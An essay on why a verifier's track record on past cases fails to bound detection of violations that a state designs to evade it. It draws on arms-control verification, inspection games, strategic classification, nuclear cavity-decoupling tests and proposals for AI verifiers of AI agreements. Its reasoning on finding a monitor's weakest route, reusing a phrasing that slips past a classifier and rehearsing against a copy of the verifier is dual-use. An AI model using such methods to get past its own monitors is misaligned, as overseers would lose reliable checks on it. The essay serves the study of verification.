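# Why accuracy records on past cases fail against a state that designs violations around a verifier

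## Track records and why rival states might rely on them

Verification in arms control means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Inspectors and instruments such as seismometers and cameras do part of this work, and national intelligence services do much of the rest. The *verifier* is the body, sensor network or AI system that delivers the judgement. The *evader* is a state that breaks the agreement and tries to get away with it.

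*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that in nuclear arms control, the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks as a third party. Either way, some state relies on a verifier it did not build. If a rival built it, the state has to wonder whether it will overlook the rival's cheating, raise false accusations, or double as a spying device. A neutral builder eases the suspicion of bad faith, but a third party may take longer to set up and lacks the intelligence services of a major power.

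*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the negotiations between Washington and Moscow in early 1963 over a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two governments bargained over how many visits to suspicious sites to allow. Khrushchev offered three a year and the Americans wanted seven. Each government based its figure on how much doubt it would accept, not on a seismologist's calculation. The talks on a full ban failed, and the treaty the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests. A verifier that both trusted to tell bombs from earthquakes would have removed one of their disagreements, though they had others.

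### Two grounds for trust

A state can come to trust a verifier in two ways. It can give the verifier cases whose answers it already knows and count the mistakes. Computer scientists call this *black-box testing* because the tester looks only at inputs and outputs. Or it can study the verifier's *internals*, such as its sensor locations, detection thresholds, inspection procedures and source code. For an AI system, the internals include the weights, the numbers set during training that determine its answers.

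Black-box testing produces a *track record*, the verifier's rate of right and wrong judgements on past cases whose truth is known. International bodies already reason this way. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, recommends an AI system to process the declarations that states file about their chemical industries. Roughly 90 states file them, in six languages and at lengths from half a page to more than 2,000 pages, and staff now enter the contents by hand. Drawing on the IAEA's experience with similar tools, the advisers want the OPCW to benchmark the system against reference datasets with known answers and to set error rates that trigger a review. They would start with a small batch under close human supervision and expand as confidence grows. This is a sensible way to test whether the system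 reads documents correctly, but noticing a false declaration that appears to be in order is a different task.

A track record appeals to rival states because it takes little effort to produce and both sides can check it. The cases already exist and only need to be run, and each side can bring its own cases and count the results itself. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts as evidence that rivals can test together before they agree on anything political. The group spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system of the nuclear test-ban treaty.

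And a record gives away almost no secrets, which may matter most. Daley takes from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman the argument that access cuts both ways: whatever lets a monitor see that a state is complying may also expose weaknesses that the monitor's government could exploit in a war. An inspector who wants to know how a country uses its AI chips could learn how fast it can mobilise computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which buildings do military work. Opening up the verifier raises a similar problem for whoever built it, because sensor limits and detection methods are often secret too. A list of right and wrong answers on old cases avoids most of this. (Most, because somebody who may put enough questions to a system can start to work out how it decides.)

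A state deciding whether to trust an AI verifier may have only the verifier's track record to rely on. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses Llama 3.1, among other models, in its calculations, and the largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters. A state that had the weights of a verifier that size could not read through them and list the inputs on which the verifier will err. Researchers can identify some of what happens inside such models, but this gives far less assurance than a short, readable program does. If the builder also keeps the weights secret, the other state has only past answers to go on.

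### What the numbers count

Two rates describe a verifier's record. An everyday example of a verifier is the alarm gate at a shop door, which sounds when a security tag passes through it.

The *detection rate* is the share of real violations that the verifier flags. If 100 people walk out with tagged goods they have not paid for and the gate sounds for 95 of them, its detection rate is 95 per cent. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of innocent cases that it flags. If 1,000 customers pay and the gate sounds for four of them because the cashier forgot to remove a tag, that rate is 0.4 per cent. Neither rate is much use without the other, because a gate that sounds for everybody has a detection rate of 100 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 100 per cent.

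It also matters who was walking through the gate. A *natural case* is one that nobody shaped to fool this verifier. It can still be a violation, as when a shopper forgets to pay for a scarf and walks out with it. A *designed violation* is one whose form somebody chose because they expect the verifier to miss it. A thief commits one by lining a bag with metal foil, knowing that foil blocks the gate's signal.

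In nuclear test monitoring, earthquakes and bomb tests that governments conduct openly are natural cases. A test inside a large underground cavity, which muffles the seismic waves, is a designed violation. Designed violations are also possible under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose schedules list the chemicals that states must declare. The OPCW's advisers worry about ways to synthesise chemical warfare agents from unlisted ingredients, and they suggest that the organisation use AI to find such "blind spots" before somebody else does.

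The shop's 95 per cent figure is based on whoever happened to come in, and it does not show how many of them were carrying foil.

### The violations nobody found

Another defect in the record comes from how people learn the truth about past cases. The shop learns of a theft only if the gate sounds, a clerk sees it, or the thief later confesses. A theft that isn't discovered in one of these ways is never recorded as a theft.

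A little algebra shows how large the effect can be. Let *d* be the verifier's true detection rate, and let *r* be the chance that a violation it missed comes to light in some other way, through a defector, say, or a foreign spy. Of all violations, a share *d* becomes known because the verifier caught them, and a share (1 − *d*)*r* becomes known although it did not. The detection rate that anybody can compute from known violations is therefore

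*d* / (*d* + (1 − *d*)*r*).

Suppose the verifier catches half of all violations, and one in ten of those it misses surfaces later. Its apparent detection rate is then 0.5 / 0.55, or about 91 per cent. If no missed violation ever surfaces, the apparent rate is 100 per cent, whatever the true rate.

Violations that are never discovered are also counted as correct clearances. Suppose a verifier judges 1,000 cases, of which 100 are violations, and never raises a false alarm. It catches 50 of the violations and misses 50, and five of the misses are discovered later. The other 45 look exactly like innocent cases that the verifier correctly cleared, so the record shows five mistakes and 99.5 per cent accuracy, when the verifier actually made 50 mistakes.

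A shop can count its stock to find out that goods are missing, even when nobody saw them go. States seldom have so good a check, and the closest substitute is a second source of information. The history of the IAEA suggests how much can depend on one. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. Those cases are in the record because somebody else was looking, and no one knows how many others went unreported.

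The bias is probably largest for the cases that matter most here. A government that works to defeat inspectors, as Iraq did in the 1990s, also has strong reason to hide its violations from spies and defectors. So *r* is likely to be lower for careful evaders than for careless ones, and careless evaders will be overrepresented among the known violations.

Testers can avoid this problem by staging violations themselves, because they then know which cases are violations. However, the staged cases include only violations that the testers thought of and had the resources to stage.

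### What an AI agreement would ask of its verifier

Much recent thinking about verifiers concerns agreements to limit or monitor AI. Verifying these agreements would be hard, and the verifier would start with no history of real violations on which it could be judged.

Baker and colleagues consider rules on activities that occupy thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. They call the inspected party the Prover and divide the verifier's work into four tasks. The verifier must confirm that the Prover did the computing it declared, that this computing complied with the rules, that the declared data centres ran no large undeclared jobs, and that no large undeclared data centres exist. They propose six largely independent layers of checking: security features built into the chips, taps on the network cables between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes,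 interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

They assume that an intelligent state that wants to cheat will look for whichever of the four tasks the verifier does worst and cheat there, so the regime as a whole is roughly as good as its performance on that task. But they acknowledge that a state might instead spread small violations over several tasks, or find the weakest spot too expensive to use. They think the layers that rely on people could offer some assurance fairly soon, but that states will probably be able to get round the chips, taps and sensors until much more research is done.

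Scher and Thiergart set an even stricter standard. They consider a state that has the chips in its possession and spends billions of dollars on subverting the checks. Against such a state, they write, verification and enforcement should make cheating several orders of magnitude costlier, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long as it normally would. They still see value in weaker measures, especially in combination.

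In one of Scher and Thiergart's proposals, country X writes a classifier, a program that sorts text into "permitted" and "not permitted", and country Y must run it on everything that goes into and comes out of its AI models. They think the classifier could miss most violations and still work, because a useful violation would take many queries and a single detection would be serious. A classifier that catches only 5 per cent of forbidden queries has a better than 99 per cent chance of catching at least one of 100, but only if each query has an independent chance of being caught. If Y finds one form of words that gets through and uses it every time, the classifier will miss all 100. Scher and Thiergart recognise this danger and want to keep the classifier and its judgements hidden from Y.

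### AI systems as treaty verifiers

In Baker and colleagues' scheme, fixed programs, human auditors or AI auditors could carry out the technical tests. An AI auditor could devise new tests during an audit, and its owners could erase any secrets from its memory afterwards, but Baker and colleagues find it unclear when AI agents will be capable and reliable enough for this. Scher and Thiergart describe an "evaluations bot" that two rivals would build together and both trust to examine each other's models. The bot would have to be competent, trustworthy and robust to adversaries. A good record on past cases bears directly on its competence.

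President Trump brought the idea to the UN General Assembly in September 2025, when he announced a US-led effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the proposal "brilliant", but Fluegel knows of no expert who expects AI to verify compliance alone (Fluegel 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*). Equipment that makes medicines can also make weapons, and an observer cannot easily tell which it is making. The convention also has no standing verification regime, so there is no archive of judged cases on which to test an AI system.

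Little has followed. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on the blog The Trench by a veteran of the convention's meetings, describes the American side event in Geneva that December. The keynote speaker mentioned verification in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI. When someone from an NGO asked how to ensure that AI-assisted verification works, the panel avoided the question.

The proposals of 2026 are more modest or more mechanical. The OPCW's advisers would leave every final decision to human experts and keep member states fully informed about how the organisation uses AI. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that takes a digital fingerprint of all traffic in and out of a data centre, so that the operator can later show that its declared work matches the fingerprint. Such a device needs far less judgement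 than an AI auditor does. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of the field, leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Inspection also has limits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a four-level scale for AI audits whose top level includes monitoring for active deception. The scale's inventors consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

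A state deciding whether to trust a rival's verifier will be tempted to look at its track record, and two questions bear on whether it should. The first is how much a record of correctly judging, say, a thousand earthquakes and openly conducted tests shows about whether the verifier would catch a violation that the rival designed to evade it. The second is whom it helps more to know how the verifier works, since a state with that knowledge can find faults and demand repairs, but can also use the same faults to cheat.

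## Why average accuracy does not bound the detection of a designed violation

A track record estimates how often a verifier catches the kinds of violation that occurred in the past, but a state planning a violation chooses which kind to commit. If the verifier is much weaker against some kinds than others, and the state can work out which, its risk of detection may be far lower than the record suggests.

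Suppose a treaty caps how much of some dangerous material each state may hold, and an inspectorate checks. A state can cheat by *route A*, which is to divert material from a plant it has declared and falsify the plant's books. Or it can take *route B* and build a secret plant. In the past, 90 per cent of violators used route A, and the inspectors caught 99 per cent of them. The other 10 per cent used route B, and the inspectors caught 40 per cent of those. If every past violation has since come to light, the inspectorate's record is

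0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.931, or 93.1 per cent.

An evader who knows the detection rate for each route builds a secret plant and faces a 40 per cent chance of detection. There may also be a *route C* that no state has tried, such as buying the material abroad, and the inspectors might catch only 5 per cent of the states that tried it. The record contains no such purchases, so nobody could estimate the 5 per cent rate from it.

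The *worst-case detection rate* is the chance of catching the violation that the verifier is least likely to catch, among those the evader can carry out. Here it is 40 per cent if the evader can use only routes A and B, and 5 per cent if C is also available. The record is an average weighted by how often past violators chose each route, and the next evader can choose differently.

An accuracy record does set a minimum detection rate for common routes. The inspectors missed 6.9 per cent of all past violations. Even if all those misses were on one route, that route's miss rate would be at most 0.069/*w*, where *w* is its share of past violations. The detection rate is therefore at least 92 per cent on route A and at least 31 per cent on route B. The record sets no minimum for a route that accounted for less than 6.9 per cent of violations, because the inspectors could have missed every violation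 on it and still have the same record. Violations designed to beat this inspectorate are likely to be rare or absent in its files.

Anyone who has the data should break the record down by route, but the weak routes tend to have few cases. In a record of 300 violations where only 30 used route B and inspectors caught 12 of those, the true detection rate for route B could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 58 per cent. The breakdown also gives no rate for route C, which does not appear in the record.

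### What 300 catches in a row can show

Even a perfect record does not rule out misses. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or even no complications from the new keyhole operations, of a formula often called the rule of three. If something has not happened in *n* cases, and *n* is above 30, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its probability is about 3/*n*. A verifier that has caught 300 out of 300 violations therefore has a miss rate below about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

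The rule comes from finding the highest miss rate that could plausibly produce such a streak. If the true miss rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 catches in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 0.049. At any higher miss rate, the chance would be smaller, so the streak would occur less than one time in 20.

Multiplying 0.99 by itself 300 times assumes that every violation had the same chance of getting through and that the outcomes were independent. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, lists both conditions. A surgeon's cases can roughly meet them as long as the patients keep coming from the same population, because patients don't try to make the surgery fail. An evader who picks a route because the verifier is weak there breaks the first condition.

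Suppose inspectors catch every violation except purchases of material abroad, of which they catch 5 per cent, and that one past violation in 1,000 was such a purchase. There is then about a 75 per cent chance that a run of 300 violations contains no miss. Applying the rule of three to that run gives a miss rate below 1 per cent, which is correct, since the overall miss rate is 0.095 per cent. Yet a state that decides to buy the material abroad has a 95 per cent chance of escaping detection. The 1 per cent limit applies to the next violation from the same source as the previous 300, and this state is a different source.

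### How much detection deters

A 40 per cent chance of detection is much worse than 93.1 per cent, but it may still be enough to deter a state. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) cites a 1972 IAEA document for the purpose of nuclear inspections, which is to deter a state "by the risk of early detection". If the punishment is severe enough, a state may give up a violation that it would probably get away with.

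Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, works out how much detection this takes. Let a state gain *g* from a violation that the verifier misses and lose *c* from one that it catches, and count compliance as zero. If the chance of detection is *d*, the violation is worth (1 − *d*)*g* − *dc* on average. That is negative, and the state does better to comply, whenever

*d* > *g* / (*g* + *c*).

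With a gain of 1 and a loss of 4, the threshold is 1/5, or 20 per cent. A secret plant is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1 to the state, so it does not build one. The gap between 93.1 and 40 per cent does not change this decision, because both figures are above the threshold. A purchase abroad is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75, so inspection does not deter it.

The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If the gain from success rises to 4, equal to the loss from detection, the secret plant is attractive whenever the chance of detection is below 50 per cent. If the gain is nine times the loss, the threshold is 90 per cent. A state that believes a hidden weapon would secure its survival may well value the gain that highly.

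The penalty for detection, *c*, is also uncertain, because the verifier does not impose it. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that a risk of detection may fail to deter a state that does not expect the consequences to outweigh its gains. Those consequences depend on world opinion, the injured country's political response, and whether that country takes military measures to restore its position or goes further. A government that expects nothing worse than a protest has a *c* close to zero and a threshold close to 100 per cent.

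False alarms raise the threshold slightly. If the verifier falsely accuses an innocent state with probability *α*, and the state loses *f* when accused, compliance is worth −*fα* instead of zero. The detection rate must then exceed (*g* + *fα*)/(*g* + *c*). In the example, a 10 per cent false-alarm rate and a loss of 1 per accusation raise the threshold from 20 to 22 per cent.

Avenhaus reports that officials and political scientists often object to calculations like these because the calculations treat a state that has ratified a treaty as a possible cheat. He answers that nobody can show that complying is a state's best choice without working out what the state would get by cheating.

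### Choosing the setting by lot

So far the inspectorate has worked in one way only. Call its present practice *books first*: most of the staff audit declared plants. It could instead work *search first*, with most of the staff looking for secret plants. Suppose that it would then catch only 50 per cent of diversions but 90 per cent of secret plants. It could also draw lots each year, using books first with probability *x* and search first otherwise. Its detection rates would be

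- on route A: 0.99*x* + 0.50(1 − *x*)
- on route B: 0.40*x* + 0.90(1 − *x*)

The two rates are equal, at about 70 per cent, when *x* is about 0.40. Any other value of *x* lowers one of them and gives the evader a better route.

| | Books first | Search first | Drawn by lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection on route A | 99% | 50% | 70% |
| Detection on route B | 40% | 90% | 70% |
| Record on the past mix of violations | 93% | 54% | 70% |
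| Worst case over A and B | 40% | 50% | 70% |

Anyone who ranked these options by their record on past violations would choose books first, whose worst-case detection rate is the lowest of the three. Search first would rank last, although its worst-case rate is higher than that of books first. The lottery has the highest worst-case rate but gives up 23 points of average accuracy.

Whether the guarantee justifies that trade-off depends on the stakes. If the state gains 1 from an undetected secret plant and loses 4 if caught, a 40 per cent chance of detection is already enough to deter it, so the lottery adds no deterrence on these two routes. If the gain is 4, deterrence requires a 50 per cent chance of detection. In that case the books-first policy fails to deter a plant on route B, while the lottery deters one on either route.

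The evader can know the lottery's odds, but the draw must stay secret until the evader has committed itself. If it sees the inspectors' setting first, it builds a secret plant in a books-first year and diverts material in a search-first year, and detection falls to about 46 per cent. If it can also wait for a books-first year, detection falls to 40 per cent and the lottery provides no benefit.

Avenhaus gives an everyday example of people detecting a random inspection in advance. In 1997 the city treasurer of Munich complained that fines from fare dodgers brought in only about half of what the ticket inspectors cost. In Avenhaus's model, fines and costs should balance, and Munich's actual figures roughly satisfied the model's formula for how often to check. Avenhaus attributes the shortfall partly to habitual fare dodgers recognising the inspectors before being checked.

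The 70 per cent figure applies only to the routes included in the calculation. If inspectors would catch 5 per cent of purchases abroad under either setting, choosing between the settings at random, whatever the odds, cannot raise that 5 per cent.

### Inspection games

The choice between books first and search first is a small *inspection game*, a mathematical model of an inspector with limited resources and someone who may want to break the rules. According to Avenhaus, the first serious attempts at such models date from the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of arms control inspections. Avenhaus and Krieger separate these games from quality control and accident prevention, where inspectors face no strategic adversary. A factory can estimate its defect rate from a sample of light bulbs because the defects were not designed to escape inspection.

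In an early study for the RAND Corporation, *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) warned that, to make detection less likely, somebody may tamper with the population from which inspectors draw their samples. His examples were goods on an assembly line and seismic events under a nuclear test ban. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) wrote that an inspector who uses data to decide between "legal" and "illegal" faces an ordinary hypothesis-testing problem, except that the inspected party can manipulate the data.

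Dresher's game also includes time. An inspector has fewer visits than there are periods, and the evader can count the visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives the general solution. In the smallest case, there are two years and one visit. The evader wants to violate once, and gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if the inspector visits that year. If the inspector visits in the first year, the evader sees this and can violate in the second without risk. The inspector should therefore usually save the visit for the second year, but not always, because then the evader could violate in the first year without risk.

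The inspector's best plan is to visit in the first year with probability 1/3. An evader who violates in the first year then succeeds with probability 2/3 and is caught with probability 1/3, for an expected payoff of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. An evader who waits violates in the second year only if the inspector has already used the visit. This happens with probability 1/3 and gains the evader 1. Otherwise the evader complies and gets nothing, so the expected payoff from waiting is also 1/3. As with the lottery between settings, the inspector's plan gives the evader no reason to prefer either option.

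In Avenhaus's model with false alarms, an inspector who is free to skip inspections cannot get the state to comply with certainty. If the state were sure to comply, inspections would produce only costs and false alarms, so the inspector would prefer to skip them, and a state that expected this would cheat.

Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, found a way around this in a related game. The inspector announces the odds and commits to them. The other side has promised to obey the treaty, so it can hardly respond by threatening to cheat. Von Stengel imagines a "roulette wheel" whose odds both sides can verify, and shows that the evader then complies as long as any visits remain.

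Commitment deters violations less once the inspector has used up the visits. In the two-year game, the evader complies in the first year but still violates in the second if the inspector has already made the visit. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could fix the overall frequency of inspections instead of their number, and use a public randomising device to decide when they happen.

### When disguise costs something

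In the inspectorate example, an evader could switch routes freely. Switching usually takes money or effort, and computer scientists have studied how a verifier can use this. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children from homes with many books do well at school. If a school admitted pupils on this basis, parents would soon buy books that nobody in the home reads.

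The model has two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, which is a rule for accepting or rejecting cases. Contestant sees the rule and may alter his case, at a cost, before Jury judges it. Acceptance is worth 1 to him and rejection −1, so he will alter a case that would be rejected if he can get it accepted at a cost below 2. Jury wants to classify the case correctly as it was before he altered it. This fits a designed violation well, because a state that disguises a violation has still committed it.

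Suppose a school wants pupils whose families own more than 100 books, and a family will spend up to the price of 40 books to get its child in. The school should then require 140. Families with more than 100 books will buy enough to reach 140, while families with fewer won't find it worth the money. On data from before families knew the rule, requiring 140 looks like a mistake because it turns away every family with between 100 and 140 books. A school that chose the rule that was most accurate on that data would require 100 and let in any family with more than 60.

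Hardt and colleagues prove that a rule of this shape is best for a broad class of cost functions, roughly those in which each state has a fixed cost regardless of how a person reached it. They also give an efficient method for finding a nearly optimal threshold from labelled examples. For cost functions in general, they prove that no efficient method can always get close to the optimum unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

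They tested the method on 7,076 reviews from a Brazilian website, half of them spam. They assigned a low cost to changes a spammer can make freely, such as altering the number of words, and a higher cost to changes that defeat the spam's purpose, such as removing a link. Then they computed how spammers would best respond to each classifier. In earlier work, a standard type of classifier had done well on these reviews. With only a small amount of gaming, a classifier of that type did worse than theirs, even when their assumed costs were somewhat wrong. No real spammers took part, so the experiment shows how a calculating spammer would respond under the assumed costs.

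A verifier that follows this advice relies on features that are hard to fake, even if easier ones separate the past cases better. But it needs to know how hard each feature is to fake, and a verifier that has never thought of route C cannot estimate how hard that route would be. The model also assumes that every Contestant values acceptance equally. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) drops that assumption, so its theory comes closer to describing states with different stakes.

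Learning from experience may not solve the problem. A common measure of a learner is its *regret*, or how much worse it did than the best single rule it could have used throughout. Ordinary regret treats the past cases as fixed. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) instead uses *Stackelberg regret*, which accounts for how people would have behaved under a different rule.

Ordinary regret and Stackelberg regret can disagree. If the inspectorate always checks the books first, informed evaders all build secret plants. Looking back over those cases, it concludes that searching first would have caught 90 per cent of them. But if it had searched first, the evaders would have diverted material instead, and it would have caught 50 per cent. Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019) prove in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* that, in the worst cases, a learner's average ordinary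 regret can shrink to zero while its Stackelberg regret never shrinks, and that the reverse can also happen.

### Why the worst case may be too pessimistic

The worst-case rate assumes that the evader knows the verifier's weakest route and can use it. Many real evaders lack that knowledge or ability, and a state deciding whether to rely on a verifier should take this seriously.

Physics rules out many disguises. A spammer can reword a message endlessly, but an underground explosion has to shake the ground, and experiments have measured how much a cavity can muffle it. Other ways to evade detection are possible but too expensive. In the example with a gain of 1 and a cost of 4, buying the material abroad is worth 0.75 to the evader before expenses, so it is not worthwhile if arranging the purchase costs more than that.

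The past record may even be evidence that secret plants are hard to build, since 90 per cent of violators diverted material from declared plants, where the inspectors caught nearly everybody, although they caught only 40 per cent of secret plants. This is a good argument if past violators knew the inspectorate's weaknesses and had the means to exploit them, but a poor one if they were careless or if the inspectorate is so new that nobody has yet had reason to study it. It also fails if many secret plants have never been discovered, because the 90 per cent figure is then too high.

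The evader also has to estimate the detection rate on route C, because nobody tells it that the rate is 5 per cent. If it thinks the rate is equally likely to be 5 or 60 per cent, because the verifier may have an informant or a sensor it does not know about, it should expect a rate of 32.5 per cent, which is above the threshold of 20 per cent. A state that knew only the published 93.1 per cent would not violate. An inaccurate record can therefore deter for as long as the evader knows only the record, and how long that lasts depends on what the evader can learn about the verifier's methods and whether it can rehearse. Testing a disguise by breaking the treaty is slow and carries some risk, but a state that has a copy of the verifier can practise on it in private.

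Finally, most serious violations involve more than one act. If buying the material takes five separate deals, and the inspectors have an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing each, they have about a 23 per cent chance of noticing at least one, which is just enough to deter. Independence matters a great deal here, as it did for Scher and Thiergart's classifier. If all five deals go through the same middleman and the inspectors do not know about him, their chance of noticing any of the deals may stay near 5 per cent.

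Together, these points make a strong case that an agreement can work with a verifier that is far from perfect. They give much less support for using the track record as evidence. Somebody still has to find out separately whether the evader can afford route C, how much it knows and how badly it wants the prize, because a count of past successes is little help with any of these. The case for relying on an imperfect verifier is also weakest when the evader has the most to gain, since such a state can pay for expensive disguises and will accept a higher risk of detection.

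### When a record transfers

A verifier's record best predicts its performance on cases that nobody chooses, such as earthquakes. If a seismic network has wrongly flagged one earthquake in 1,000 as a bomb, it will probably continue at about that rate, as long as the mix of earthquakes and the equipment stay much the same. A recorded false-alarm rate is therefore usually more trustworthy than a recorded detection rate, unless somebody has a reason to provoke false alarms. Detection rates also hold for violations caused by carelessness, such as a plant miscounting its stock.

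A record can still be good evidence about deliberate violations if it includes enough cases of every route open to the evader. By the rule of three, 300 trials of a route without a miss give 95 per cent confidence that its miss rate is below about 1 per cent. Having that confidence about all the routes at once takes somewhat more trials of each. If the evader can vary a route in ways that make detection harder, each variant needs its own trials. The IAEA plans by route in a similar way. Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues describe Pathfinder, software that helps IAEA staff analyse the paths by which a state could acquire a weapon and set detection targets for the steps along each path. The main difficulty is knowing that the list of paths is complete. Detection rates are also hard to estimate for some paths, especially those that run through undeclared facilities.

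Testers can supply some of the missing cases by playing the evader. Their results are informative about a real evader to the extent that they had similar knowledge of the verifier, similar time and money, and the freedom to choose their own method of evasion. The verifier also must not have changed since the tests in a way that allows a new method.

A record also transfers when the verifier is equally good on every route, because the evader's choice of route then doesn't change the chance of detection. Under the lottery, the inspectors catch about 70 per cent of violations whether past violators mostly diverted material or mostly built secret plants, and the next evader faces the same chance of being caught whichever they choose.

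## Explosions in cavities: what the experiments measured

Governments rarely test a way of cheating and publish the measurements, but the United States and the Soviet Union both set off nuclear explosions in underground cavities, and seismologists have compared the results. Such a cavity is meant to weaken the seismic waves from an explosion, an effect called *decoupling*. The American physicist Albert Latter developed the idea in 1959. Seismologists already had trouble telling bombs from earthquakes, and Latter raised the possibility that distant seismometers would not register the bomb at all.

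The *decoupling factor* is how many times smaller an explosion's waves are in a cavity than when it is *tamped*, or packed tightly in rock. An explosion's *yield*, the energy it releases, is usually given in kilotons. One kiloton is roughly the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT.

### How a cavity muffles an explosion

A tamped nuclear explosion melts and crushes the rock around it and permanently displaces the rock beyond that outwards. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report for the US Congress, explains that the size of the slower seismic waves is roughly proportional to the volume of new cavity the explosion creates.

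If the explosion happens in a large cavity, most of its energy goes into raising the pressure of the gas inside, and the pressure on the walls is far lower than it would be in a tight hole. If the wall pressure is low enough, the rock stays elastic, so it gives a little and then recovers. Rock that is overstressed stays deformed.

An explosion is *fully decoupled* when the surrounding rock stays elastic throughout. The gas still pushes on the cavity walls and sends out some waves, which a bigger cavity would not weaken further. Doubling the cavity's volume halves the gas pressure, but that pressure then acts on a larger cavity, and in elastic rock the two effects cancel.

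When an explosion is too powerful for its cavity, the rock near the walls gives way and the explosion is only *partially decoupled*, which makes the results hard to predict. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a very small cavity produces larger seismic waves than no cavity at all, because less energy goes into melting rock and more into shaking it. As the cavity grows, the waves shrink steeply, so a modest error about the rock or the bomb can change the signal greatly.

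### Cowboy, Salmon and Sterling

Heusinkveld (1981) recounts in *Calculations on Seismic Coupling of Underground Explosions in Salt* that Latter and his colleagues calculated that a cavity in salt might reduce an explosion's seismic waves by a factor of 300. They had no cavity explosion to check this against, and compared their calculation with the recorded waves of a nuclear test in tuff, a rock made of volcanic ash.

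American researchers ran the first check in 1959, in a series called Cowboy. They set off chemical explosives in salt near Winnfield, Louisiana, some in tight holes and some in cavities, and compared the seismic waves. Their first estimates of the decoupling factor ranged from 100 to 150. Chemical explosives later proved less efficient in a large cavity than in a tight hole, so part of the apparent muffling came from a weaker explosion. With a correction for this, the Office of Technology Assessment puts the factor for full decoupling at about 70.

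Two of the Cowboy shots were too powerful for their cavity, a sphere less than four metres across. Heusinkveld reports that the cavity reduced the waves by a measured factor of about 20 for a 421-kilogram charge and about 10 for an 863-kilogram charge. Roughly doubling the explosive halved that factor, so the waves became about four times as large.

The first nuclear measurement of decoupling came from two explosions in a salt dome in Mississippi. Salmon, a tamped explosion of 5.3 kilotons, left a cavity with a radius of 16.7 metres. In 1966 the Americans set off Sterling, a 0.38-kiloton explosion, inside it. A computer calculation just before the test predicted a decoupling factor of about 125. The National Research Council's *Dealing with Evasive Underground Nuclear Testing* (2012), an appendix to a US National Academies review of the test-ban treaty, gives the measured factor as about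 72, while Heusinkveld used a measured value of about 54. A later re-examination of the data found that Sterling was almost fully decoupled, so a larger cavity would not have raised the factor much.

People have quoted the figure of 70 ever since, often for bombs far larger than Sterling.

### Azgir and Mill Yard

In 1971 the Soviet Union set off a tamped explosion of 64 kilotons in a salt dome at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan. It left a cavity with an average diameter of 74 metres, where the Soviets exploded a bomb of 8 to 10 kilotons in 1976. No treaty forbade the 1976 test, but it is the only well-measured cavity explosion above 1 kiloton, so it is the best evidence of what a large designed violation would look like.

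The bomb was too powerful for the cavity, so the test was only partially decoupled. Many stations in Europe and Asia recorded it, as did some as far away as Canada. Press reports at the time described it as a decoupled nuclear test.

The 1971 explosion had a seismic magnitude of 6.06 and the 1976 one 4.06. Each whole step in magnitude is a tenfold change in the size of the waves, so the second explosion's waves were a hundredth the size of the first's. If wave size is proportional to yield, the smaller bomb accounts for a factor of 6.4 to 8, and the cavity accounts for the remaining factor of roughly 12 to 15. This is the decoupling factor, and the National Research Council gives the same range.

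Mill Yard, an American nuclear explosion in Nevada in 1985, is harder to interpret. The testers used a hemispherical cavity with a radius of 11 metres in soft rock. The Office of Technology Assessment reported a decoupling factor of 70, based on a comparison with a tamped test called Diamond Beech. But Diamond Beech was about 100 times more powerful and took place elsewhere, and the instruments were close to the explosions. The National Research Council later called the amount of decoupling uncertain.

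The nuclear evidence is mainly one small explosion with almost full decoupling and one large explosion with partial decoupling. The National Research Council finds this surprising, because opponents of a test ban had cited decoupling for 50 years as a main obstacle to verification. The United States gave decoupling experiments priority only at very small yields.

### What a perfect record on tamped tests leaves out

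From the Azgir data, the National Research Council calculates that a fully decoupled 1-kiloton explosion at the same place and depth would have a magnitude of 2.4. A tamped 1-kiloton explosion there would have a magnitude of about 4.2.

Suppose one seismic network detects everything above magnitude 4.0 and another detects everything above 2.3. Both have detected every past tamped test of 1 kiloton or more, so both have perfect records. But only the second would detect the fully decoupled test, whose waves would have to be about 40 times larger for the first to detect it. More tamped tests of that size would not reveal this difference, however many there were.

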